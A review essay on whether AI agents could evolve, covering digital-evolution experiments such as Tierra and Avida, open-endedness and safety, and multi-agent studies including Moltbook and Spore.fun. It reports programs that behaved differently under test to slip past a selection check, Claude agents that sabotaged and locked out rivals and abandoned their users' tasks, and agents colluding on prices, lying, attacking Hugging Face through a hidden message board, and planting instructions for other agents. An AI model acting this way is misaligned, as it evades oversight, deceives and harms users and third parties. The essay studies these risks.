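#### Humans and AI as one unit

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) proposes a different transition, in which people and their AI devices come to evolve as pairs. The closest precedent is the complex cell, which arose when one microbe took in another and the two began to reproduce together.

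For selection to act on pairs, the pairs must differ in ways that affect their success, and offspring pairs must resemble their parents. Rainey argues that outside circumstances can create these conditions before the partners evolve a way to create them themselves. In one experiment, researchers grew red and green bacteria together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they picked the 30 communities closest to an equal mixture and used two samples from each to start the next 60. The green bacteria grew faster, but selection among communities overcame this advantage, and both kinds survived through 35 rounds. When the researchers picked communities at random instead, the green bacteria took over every one.

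Human customs or laws could do what the researchers did. Suppose everyone had to carry an AI device that learned from its user, and parents had to copy its contents to their children's devices. Families would then pass on both genes and AI, and selection could favour combinations that worked well together. Rainey expects that people and their AI would become increasingly dependent on each other, until the rule was no longer necessary. Rainey also worries that governments or religious groups could use the inherited software to steer people's behaviour.

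The rule would be easy to set up, but selection on the pairs would be slow because they reproduce at the pace of human generations. A variant with a 10% advantage needs 48 generations to grow from 1% to half of a population, which would take about 1,200 years at 25 years per generation. Companies also update software on millions of devices at once, which could erase the differences between families. People may well become dependent on AI much sooner, through learning and habit, but that alone would not make them part of a new evolutionary individual.

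Rainey and Hochberg returned to the idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). According to a release on the article from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, participants in many past transitions lost some of their autonomy, and the outcome this time will depend more on societies and institutions than on technology. A merger could therefore also weaken human control. People might keep the legal right to decide which AI systems get copied but become unable to live without them.

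Rainey (2023) also considers an outcome other than a merger, warning in an article for the magazine *Max Planck Research* that AI systems able to replicate and vary would evolve by natural selection and could spread beyond human control.

### Facts and the burden of proof

All sides agree that blind selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous, and Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of such systems. They disagree partly about facts. Researchers could measure whether more capable agents get around restrictions more often, and whether customers keep agents that deceive them. Boudry cites evidence that newer models do better on alignment tests, which check whether an AI behaves as its developers intend. But if the tests cover only outward behaviour, the results could mean either that the models are safer or that they have become better at passing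 tests.

It should also be possible to measure how close AI systems are to an ecosystem setting. Rana and Singh argue that the distinction between breeding and ecosystems is of little use to regulators without measurable thresholds. They point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory during one continuous run. Continual Harness involves inherited change but not independent reproduction.

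More data will not settle who bears the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration formulated for environmental threats. Under this principle, where harm could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

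Boudry objects that the principle counts the risks of a technology but not the harm of going without it. For example, opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots although COVID-19 caused far more of them. Boudry also doubts that AI experts are the right people to judge whether machines will develop drives of their own, a question on which psychologists and biologists have more to say. Boudry accepts, however, that a special rule may be justified for truly catastrophic and irreversible risks.

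A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would give up few obvious benefits, so even someone who thinks the danger is remote could support it. Müller and his co-authors also want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". That could restrict anyone who downloads, alters and shares an open-weight model, so the case for it depends much more on how likely one thinks the danger is.

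## Whether evolving programs keep producing new abilities

Self-copying agents would be far more dangerous if evolution kept adding to their abilities than if it only made them better at copying. Researchers have studied this question for decades with programs much simpler than AI agents. Those programs evolved abilities that nobody had planned, but sooner or later new abilities mostly stopped appearing. Language models may change this because they can propose useful changes, whereas the older systems relied on random ones.

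### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra to see what evolution would invent when nobody told it what to aim for. As Ray (1991) explains in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, its world is a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. The program works in four steps:

1. It searches the memory for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and works out its length from their positions.
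2. It reserves an empty block of that length.
3. It finds its copying routine, which has a marker pattern of its own, and uses it to copy itself into the block one instruction at a time.
4. It releases the copy, which gets its own simulated processor, and starts again.

Tierra occasionally flips a random bit. When memory is about 80% full, Tierra starts deleting programs, beginning with those that are old or make many errors. A program can write only to its own memory, but it can read and run other programs' code.

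That last rule made parasites possible. In one mutant, a flipped bit turned the marker of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring that lacked the routine. When one of these offspring searched for the missing routine, it found the right pattern in a neighbour and ran the neighbour's code. These parasites did well in runs that favoured small programs. When they crowded out their hosts, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and died off, and the hosts recovered.

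Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, but a parasite of 51 instructions got around it. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, took over the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves. They drove the parasites to extinction. Some of their descendants could reproduce only beside similar programs, and cheaters of 27 instructions then exploited this cooperation.

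Parasitism was a new ability that Ray had not planned, but it was only a small step from what Tierra already allowed. One flipped bit was enough to produce it, and the parasite gained its advantage by losing code that it could use from other programs.

Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly for safety. Programs evolving in the machine code of real computers might become viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing.

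### How a complex ability evolved in Avida

Tierra mostly favours programs that copy themselves quickly. Avida, a system that Tierra inspired, also rewards programs for solving logic problems, by running them faster. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how random mutation and selection can produce an ability that needs many parts.

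The hardest problem was a function called EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs had only one basic logic instruction, and EQU required at least five uses of it. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU took 19 instructions.

Each population started with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but not solve any logic problem, and evolved for about 16,000 generations. Performing either of the two simplest logic functions doubled a program's speed, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

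| Functions that earned extra speed | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed because selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which other populations built EQU. They failed even though they tried more variants than the populations in the first row, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population mutation by mutation. The first program in it to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for the task, and 22 of those also served simpler functions.

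Performance did not improve at every step. In the same population, the mutation just before EQU appeared more than halved the program's fitness, yet EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that mutation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent also had ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

The researchers chose to reward EQU, so it was not an unplanned capability, but the experiment suggests what such a capability would require. For agents with none of the necessary skills to evolve a way of persuading strangers to lend them server time, each stage would probably have to help them leave more copies. Agents built on language models can already write messages and search for servers, so they may have only a few stages left.

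Blocking one route might not help much either. EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 reduced sets of rewards, and the drop from 46% to 34% could be due to chance.

### Programs that played dead

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, once tried to stop a population of programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe this in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts of evolving programs that surprised their makers. Ofria's system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

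Copying speeds held steady for a while, then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and variants had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. These variants seemed harmless in the test but copied quickly once back in the main population.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising, because variants now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. A variant that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

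This case bears on Boudry and Friederich's argument that an AI must already be selfish before it can hide its selfishness. Avida's programs have no motives and are unaware of being tested. The test removed variants that copied quickly during it, so it favoured those that copied quickly only at other times. A safety test could have the same effect on AI agents if it determines which variants survive and the variants can in any way distinguish the test from normal operation.

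The story shows that this can happen but not how often, because Lehman and colleagues selected their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both started with a hand-written program. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with random code and offered no rewards. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and treated each string as a program in a tiny language. In every round, their software joined the programs in random pairs and ran each pair as one program, which could overwrite any part of itself. The software then separated the two halves and returned them to the soup.

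In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. These programs were rarely there from the start, since only three of another 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

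Two of the same researchers helped revise that conclusion two years later. The 2024 experiments could detect self-copying only after it had spread. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that can detect a single self-copying program. They used it to compare the soup with plain guessing in a variant of the same language.

| Source of programs | Average number tested before one copied itself |
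|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more useful byte value made common | 94,000 |

Letting programs interact worked better than blind guessing, but slightly better guesses worked much better than either. Programs still had to interact for a self-copying one to spread, because programs that never meet cannot overwrite each other.

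The programming language also matters. No self-copying programs arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copying program the researchers could write by hand in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, probably too long to arise by chance. When they planted one, it often took over.

AI agents can already copy themselves, so the stages of the 2024 experiments after self-copying programs appeared are more relevant to them. In a soup that ran on a simulated Z80, a processor from the 1970s, sturdier programs replaced the first self-copying ones. The new programs used the processor's built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory, which improved their copying but gave them no other new ability.

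### Why these systems level off

*Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014), a review of the field, found that evolving systems typically show an early burst of activity and then stop changing qualitatively. Tierra is an example. In Ray's long runs, programs stayed close to their original length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to lengths of 400 to 800 within one or two million more. But according to Taylor, every run eventually reached a point where the only new variants were neither better nor worse than the old ones. Avida's programs became more complex largely because researchers had defined a graded series of nine rewards. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that most artificial evolutionary systems still reach a plateau.

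Researchers disagree about the cause. The simplest explanation is scale. Most of the systems that Taylor reviewed held a few hundred or a few thousand organisms, and even Avida's largest populations had only about 12,000. Taylor accepts that small populations probably hold evolution back, but doubts that larger and longer runs of the same systems would be enough.

Taylor puts more weight on their design. Tierra's programs can affect each other in only a few ways, mainly by finding and running each other's code, so parasites and defences could evolve but many other relationships could not. Interactions between programs seem to sustain variety. When Ray started a community with programs of 20 different lengths and no mutation, eight lengths survived. When he added a parasite, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's.

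The organisms' basic structure is also fixed. A Tierra program is always one string of code with one processor, whereas in biology single cells have joined to form animals and plants. Most of these worlds are little more than empty space with some resources. An exception was Karl Sims's simulation, in which block-shaped creatures moved under realistic physics and competed for a cube. It produced some of the most impressive results in the field. *TerraLingua* (2026) similarly argues that the older worlds contained too little meaning for evolution to build on.

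Most of these limits would be weaker for AI agents on the internet. The agents could send each other any message, write new tools and rewrite their own scaffolds, and their environment would change whenever people fixed a security flaw or launched a service. Scale might still be a limit. A population on home devices might be huge, but at three to six days per copy it would go through only about 60 to 120 generations a year, compared with 16,000 in each Avida experiment. No one knows whether the list of explanations is complete, so removing every limit on it might still not be enough for new abilities to keep appearing.

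### Whether language models remove the limit

Another obstacle is that most random changes break a program. Ray thought ordinary machine code might be too fragile to evolve much, so he designed a special language for Tierra. A language model can instead change ordinary code in ways likely to work, much as Knierim and colleagues found self-copying programs sooner by making better guesses.

#### Digital Red Queen

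In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a memory and try to crash each other. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify the warriors.

On its own, the model did badly. A warrior written in one attempt beat an average of 1.7% of 294 human-written opponents, and the best of eight attempts against each opponent beat 22.1%. The researchers then ran an evolutionary search against each opponent. In each of 1,000 steps, the system picked a warrior from an archive, had the model modify it, and kept the result if it did better than the archived warrior with the most similar behaviour. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89.1% of the opponents, far more than the model's unaided attempts did. But each warrior was a specialist, and on average it beat or tied with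 only 27.9% of the opponents.

In the main experiment, Kumar and colleagues replaced the fixed opponent with a growing set of opponents. In each round, the system evolved a new warrior to defeat the winners of earlier rounds. They ran this process 96 times from different starting warriors. The name "Red Queen" comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

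Later winners did better against human-written warriors that they had never faced, and one winner beat or tied with 84.5% of them. Winners from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed against the various human-written opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

The convergence is weak. It shows up only in averages over many runs, and at the observed rate it would take an exponential number of rounds to complete. Behaviour also changed less and less within each run, partly because the design makes each new opponent a smaller share of the total.

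The arms race thus made the programs more capable, but it drew them toward one general way of playing instead of an ever wider range. This may be because Core War has fixed rules, which might allow only a few good strategies. Every experiment used the language model, so the study does not measure how much better the model's changes were than random ones.

#### Invention without a set goal

Language models combined with selection have produced new knowledge elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found more efficient ways to multiply matrices. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents are another example. But people chose the goals for those systems. If the only measure of success is the number of copies, a population might still settle on a good way of copying and stop developing new abilities.

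*TerraLingua* comes closer to that situation. Its agents, which run on language models, live on a grid where they must gather energy to survive. They have limited lifespans, can reproduce, and can leave behind texts that later agents read and revise. Nobody gives them a final goal. The study found cooperation, division of labour, attempts at government, and branching families of texts in which later texts built on earlier ones.

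Such texts matter because the agents' weights usually stay fixed, so any lasting growth in their abilities has to come from outside the model. It is harder to say how much of this was new, because language models learn about governments and division of labour from human writing, and the agents may have been reproducing familiar ideas. Another language model identified the patterns, and it may have readily recognised institutions that resemble human ones.

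### Open-endedness and superhuman AI

Some researchers want to remove the limit. In 2024, Hughes and co-authors argued that AI must be open-ended to become superhuman. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning behind this view, which is that some problems cannot be solved by pursuing an objective specified in advance, and that people have built up much of their knowledge by exploring without one.

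If this is right, developers have a strong reason to build systems that never stop producing new abilities. The argument is less convincing for problems people can already state, since the Navier–Stokes agents had a fixed goal, and stronger for finding questions nobody has thought to ask.

Sheth and colleagues use Hughes and co-authors' definition of open-endedness, which requires a system's output to be novel to an observer who stops learning and learnable for one who continues. L(t, T) is an observer's average error in predicting the system's output at time T after watching it until time t.

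- **Novelty:** for every T after t there is a later time T\* with L(t, T\*) > L(t, T).
- **Learnability:** if t < t′ < T, then L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

Sheth and colleagues object that the first condition creates an inherent safety problem. If overseers test the system only once, what they learn will become less and less useful. They can at least expect an ordinary AI system to behave in ways that earned high rewards in training, but an open-ended system has no such objective on which to base predictions. Its goals may also change as it evolves, which would make earlier safety tests obsolete. Because small changes can have large effects later, researchers may be unable to trace a dangerous product's origin by rerunning the process.

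The second condition is more encouraging, because overseers who keep studying the system can improve their predictions, though much depends on whether they can keep up. Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system cannot be fast, novel and safe at once, so developers have to limit one of the three. They give examples, such as the slow testing that new drugs need, but no proof, and faster automated checks might ease the conflict. Novelty in this sense is not always dangerous, since a program that kept composing new kinds of music could meet both conditions.

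The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Sheth and colleagues also expect large benefits from open-ended AI and want safety research to accompany its development. But their advice relies on a developer who can slow the system down while testers catch up, and a decentralised population would not have one.

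## What groups of AI agents have done together

Researchers have studied groups of AI agents in laboratory experiments with fixed rules and in two settings where outsiders could take part. The two settings are Moltbook, the social network for agents, and Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents sold digital tokens to pay for their own computers and earn the right to reproduce.

Agents coordinate when they adjust to one another and reach a joint result. They conflict when they obstruct one another, and one agent imitates another when it adopts something the other did. Of the cases below, only Spore.fun had agents with successors that could inherit a change.

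| Case | Coordination | Conflict | Imitation | Inherited change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game (laboratory) | Groups agreed on one name | None | Agents adopted their partners' names | None |
| Markets and workplaces (laboratory) | Alliances and high prices | Lying to a partner | Following a majority or an authority | None |
| Rival tasks on one machine (laboratory) | Truces in some runs | Sabotage and lockouts | Not measured | None |
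| Moltbook (open) | Mainly bot farming | Spam and planted instructions | Disputed | No reproduction, though agents could edit their own files |
| Spore.fun (open) | Little between agents | Mainly with outside trading bots | Agents repeated insults from trolls | Settings passed to offspring |

### Laboratory experiments

#### Agreeing on a name

People can settle on a custom such as shaking hands without anyone deciding on it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models can do the same. In each run, 24 agents built on the same model played a game in random pairs. Each agent chose one of ten letters as a "name". Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its last five games, and its prompt did not mention a wider group.

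Groups on three of the four models settled on a single name within 15 rounds, while groups on the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly. In a version with only two names, agents on Llama 3.1 kept their name 99.4% of the time after a match in their first game and switched to their partner's name 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

Groups settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference. Given a choice between Q and M and no history, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By their third game they favoured M, because they did not treat mirror-image histories alike. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45% of the time.

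Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test groups as well as single agents. A test of agents without any history would have missed this bias, but a tester could find it by giving one agent the right histories, because the bias is a property of each agent. Establishing a convention, however, by definition takes at least two agents.

The researchers then planted agents that always used the other name, to see how many it took to change an established convention. In the easiest case, one agent among 48 (2%) was enough with Llama 3. With Llama 2, it took as many as 67%. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without any planted agents. Neither name was inherently better for the agents, so a convention with real consequences might be easier or harder to overturn.

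#### Markets and workplaces

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 ways a group of agents might fail. The prompts in the pricing experiment did not mention collusion, and those in the medical experiment did not tell agents to obey authority.

| Situation | What counted as a failure | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers set prices over ten rounds | Prices rose or stayed high | 1 of 5 runs with a basic prompt, 0 of 5 with advice to value long-term returns, 3 of 5 with a patient personality as well |
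| One drone describes a map to another | The first drone gave a false value | 72 of 128 reports |
| Ten agents assess a false news story | The final verdict was "true" | 6 of 10 runs |
| Five agents handle a medical case in turn | The final plan followed a senior clinician's mistake | 0 of 10 runs normally, 10 of 10 when prompts called the clinician highly experienced |

In another experiment, three agents needed the same processor, which did not have enough cheap hours for all of them. An agent that finished a stage of its work could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, the first agent moved the third ahead of the second, sometimes describing this as making an ally. When this favour was free, the first and third agents tended to take turns until the cheap hours ran out, and the second could not finish. When each favour cost $80, the alliance was temporary.

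Huang and colleagues regard these as group failures that nobody could predict from a single agent. The pricing and queue results fit that description best, because one seller cannot keep prices high if the others undercut it, and one agent cannot form an alliance. The news result fits less well. Seven of the ten agents were told to search popular sources, which carried the false story, and another agent then summarised their reports. A single model that read the same reports might have made the same mistake.

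The drone also lied partly because of its instructions, which ranked the team's score first and its own score second. In the example game that Huang and colleagues print, the drone hid the best locations from its partner and then took them itself, but the team still got the highest total available in each round. An agent with different incentives might have had no reason to lie.

With only five runs per condition, the difference between one case of collusion and three could be due to chance. But Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a pricing game with three to eight Claude agents. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public list of offers.

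Agents may set matching prices without responding to one another, because copies of one model often make the same choice independently. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave a new branch of code exactly the same name. This tendency makes it hard to tell whether agents are imitating one another or just behaving alike. Identical choices can also overload a shared system, as when agents sent 2.4 million requests to a job queue and only 117 got through.

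#### Three agents, one machine

Anthropic also studied what happens when agents' instructions clash. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. The researchers gave them four hours and ran the test 120 times with each model.

The agents, whichever model they ran on, soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of the machine and disguised their own code as harmless or as a rival's. Some of the code they used against each other copied itself.

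The models differed more in how the conflict ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or was never resolved. Agents that made peace often apologised in writing, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to decide. But agents on the two Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating, so more capable models were not always less aggressive.

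In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents ended their fight by holding a contest to see which language made the program run best. The losers gave way, and in doing so abandoned what their users had asked for. Nobody had requested this settlement, but it was a group achievement because no single agent could have bound the others to it.

The test made conflict likely, since only one language could win and the agents had enough control over the machine to shut each other out, but Anthropic says it based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use. The agents had identical weights and fought because people had given them different tasks, which is relevant to Hendrycks's argument that AI systems might favour other AI systems as their closest relatives.

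#### Groups compared with single agents

Few experiments directly compare a group of agents with the same agents working separately. Anthropic ran one in which agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In one version, 45 agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. In the other, agents worked separately, each searching an assigned part of the code.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 while producing 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Unlike the separate agents, the group's members built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and the two methods found only 12 of the same flaws. But the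 experiment does not show that the group could find a kind of flaw that no member could have found alone.

Groups can also do worse than one agent when they fail to combine what their members know. In a second test, groups of four had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models managed only 17–36%, which is worse than chance, although one agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

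A real incident provides some evidence in the other direction. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face set up a hidden message board and used methods other agents had posted there. Anderson argues that this made them more capable, and that they might otherwise have failed. If so, the group did something that at least some of its members could not have done alone, but it did so by combining skills that individual agents already had.

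### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site, modelled on Reddit, where only AI agents were supposed to post. People set up the agents, many of which run on OpenClaw. At intervals of four hours or more, the software wakes an agent, which reads the site and decides whether to write something.

#### How large it was

Moltbook's own figures greatly overstate its activity. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows the site's homepage advertising more than 2.8 million agents. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that when the site claimed 1.5 million agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them. One person could register any number of agents with a simple program.

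Far fewer accounts wrote anything. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) found 183,565 that had done so by the end of July, with about 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) had counted 181,585 by mid-June, so few new agents seem to have become active after that. Three-quarters of the accounts in Di Ciocco and colleagues' data never commented.

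#### Who was writing

In its first days, Moltbook became famous for agents that debated their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. But a security hole let anyone post as any agent. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, people had staged one of the best-known posts, in which an agent seemed to call for a secret language. The posts are therefore weak evidence that machines had begun to form a society, which is how some people read them.

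Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule posts at fairly even intervals, and a person telling it to post makes them less even. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Of six ideas that spread widely, none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

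Irregular timing is only indirect evidence of human involvement, since an agent might post irregularly for technical reasons. Li found no link between irregular timing and other possible signs, such as promotional language. The best support for the measure comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, as one would expect if their owners were paying close attention.

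Humans influenced even perfectly regular agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. It also found that people had got around the site's checks to spread spam and posts with hidden instructions for other agents. Activity on Moltbook therefore came from people and agents together, so it cannot show what agents would do on their own.

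#### Talking past each other

Agents on Moltbook mostly did not converse. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that autonomous agents returned each other's attention 23 times less often than people do on human social networks. Di Ciocco and colleagues compared the site with Reddit in 2008, soon after Reddit began letting users create their own communities. Moltbook's communities were more alike than Reddit's, and their posts drifted further from the topics in their names over time. The clearest coordination on Moltbook was artificial. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments in Li's data, a share that fell to 0.5% after the site intervened.

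Researchers disagree about how much the agents imitated one another. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of their communities and enforced them. An early study that Lai and colleagues cite found that the agents as a whole did not settle into shared norms. Both could be right if norms formed within communities but not across the site.

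Lai and colleagues followed 30,076 regularly active agents and measured how similar their texts were in meaning. Over several weeks, each agent's output became less varied, and the agents became slightly more like one another. Imitation could explain this, but so could the tendency of similar models to produce similar text.

Some agents stayed unusual. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53, and found that the owners of such agents tended to value novelty, supply material from their own interests and step in with something new when the agent began to repeat itself. The researchers chose many of these agents for their novel output, so the study can't prove that the owners' efforts caused the novelty. Still, the findings give reason to doubt that agents that talk mainly to each other will keep inventing indefinitely. They resemble the levelling off in Tierra and Avida, although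 Moltbook had no reproduction and no selection among offspring.

OpenClaw agents can rewrite their own instructions, so what they read may have had lasting effects on them. But these studies contain no evidence that the agents gained any ability as a group.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Meta executive Vishal Shah valued the site as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Agents were still posting there at the end of July.

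### Spore.fun

Spore.fun came closer than Moltbook to the conditions for evolution. Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, a secure computing company, launched it in December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) is a four-month study of it based on the agents' posts and financial records, and on interviews with two developers.

Each agent issued its own meme coin, a digital token whose price depends mostly on how much attention it attracts. The agents promoted their coins on the social network X and used the proceeds to rent computing power. They ran on processors with a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter.

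#### Inheritance and survival

An agent was allowed to reproduce once the total value of its coin reached $500,000. Its offspring received a copy of its settings file, which could include random changes to settings such as how often it posted or how it wrote its prompts. All the agents used the same language model. An agent that did not reach the target within a set time, such as 14 days, was supposed to delete itself.

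The original agent had two offspring, called Adam and Eve. The next generation had six members, the one after that had four, and the fifth and last had one. The average number of offspring per agent went from two to three over the first two generations, then fell to about 0.7, 0.25 and zero. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running, and its coin was worth $1.1 million.

These numbers show that agents inherited settings and had different numbers of offspring, but not that any inherited setting helped an agent reproduce. Nobody measured the covariance between the settings and the number of offspring, which is the covariance term of the Price equation. With only 14 agents, any such effect would also have been hard to distinguish from luck. Adam's and Eve's coins attracted large sums almost immediately, which Hu and Rong take as a sign that public attention could matter more than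 the agents' own features.

#### An arms race with human help

The most serious conflict was with other traders' bots. Whenever an agent launched a coin for its offspring, these bots bought the early supply before ordinary buyers could, and they wiped out the first round of launches. The next version spread its money across seven possible launches and kept the one the bots had affected least. A later version tried several launches in secret and announced one only when the buying looked normal.

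Hu and Rong compare this to the contest between hosts and parasites in Tierra. The comparison is loose, because in Tierra the defences arose by mutation and selection, while Spore.fun's developers wrote the new launch methods. Hu and Rong acknowledge that later generations depended on the developers' help.

#### Adam and Eve

Adam and Eve had identical settings but different experiences on X. When a developer proposed letting the community add features to their offspring, Adam rejected the idea in a post and Eve welcomed it. Tong then set different rules for each agent's descendants. Adam's would launch without protection from trading bots, while Eve's would accept human proposals and keep money in reserve.

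Hu and Rong see this as evidence that memory alone can make identical agents diverge. That is plausible, but a language model can also give different answers to the same question by chance, and two posts are too few to rule that out. The difference became hereditary only because a person wrote it into the rules.

The agents' memories also made them easy to manipulate. Trolls found that if they repeated an insult often enough, an agent would store it and start using it. In these cases the agents were imitating people. Hu and Rong do not report that agents learned useful skills from each other or accomplished anything as a group.

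Spore.fun's agents ran on sealed processors, but X could still limit or suspend their accounts, and the developers could end any of them with a kill switch. The agents were therefore not a decentralised population, even though they traded on a network without a central owner.

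## What evidence would show an evolved, unplanned capability

Suppose a population of agents began persuading strangers to lend it server time, which nobody had seen its first members do. Evolution among the agents would be only one possible explanation. The underlying model might have had the ability all along, a person might have supplied it, or someone might have switched the agents to a newer model. The population might also have succeeded because it used more computing power than any single agent had. Researchers can test each explanation, but few studies of agents have done so.

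### Ruling out other explanations

#### More computing power

A population makes many attempts at a problem, and a single agent might do just as well with as many tries. Giving the founding agent as many tokens as the population used would test this.

Comparing search methods by tokens instead of by number of programs can change the result a great deal. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 600 runs in which a language model repeatedly edited earlier programs to improve them, and compared the results with the same model's independent attempts at the same five tasks. Researchers usually allow both methods the same number of programs, but an edited program used nearly six times as many tokens on average as an independent one, because the prompt had to include the program and some of its predecessors.

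With equal tokens, evolution beat independent attempts by 5% or less in 11 of 15 combinations of task and method, and did no better in one. It won by 23–28% in the other three, which all involved the same geometry problem, where further editing of a good program kept improving the result. The comparison somewhat favours independent attempts, since it stopped while the evolved programs were still improving.

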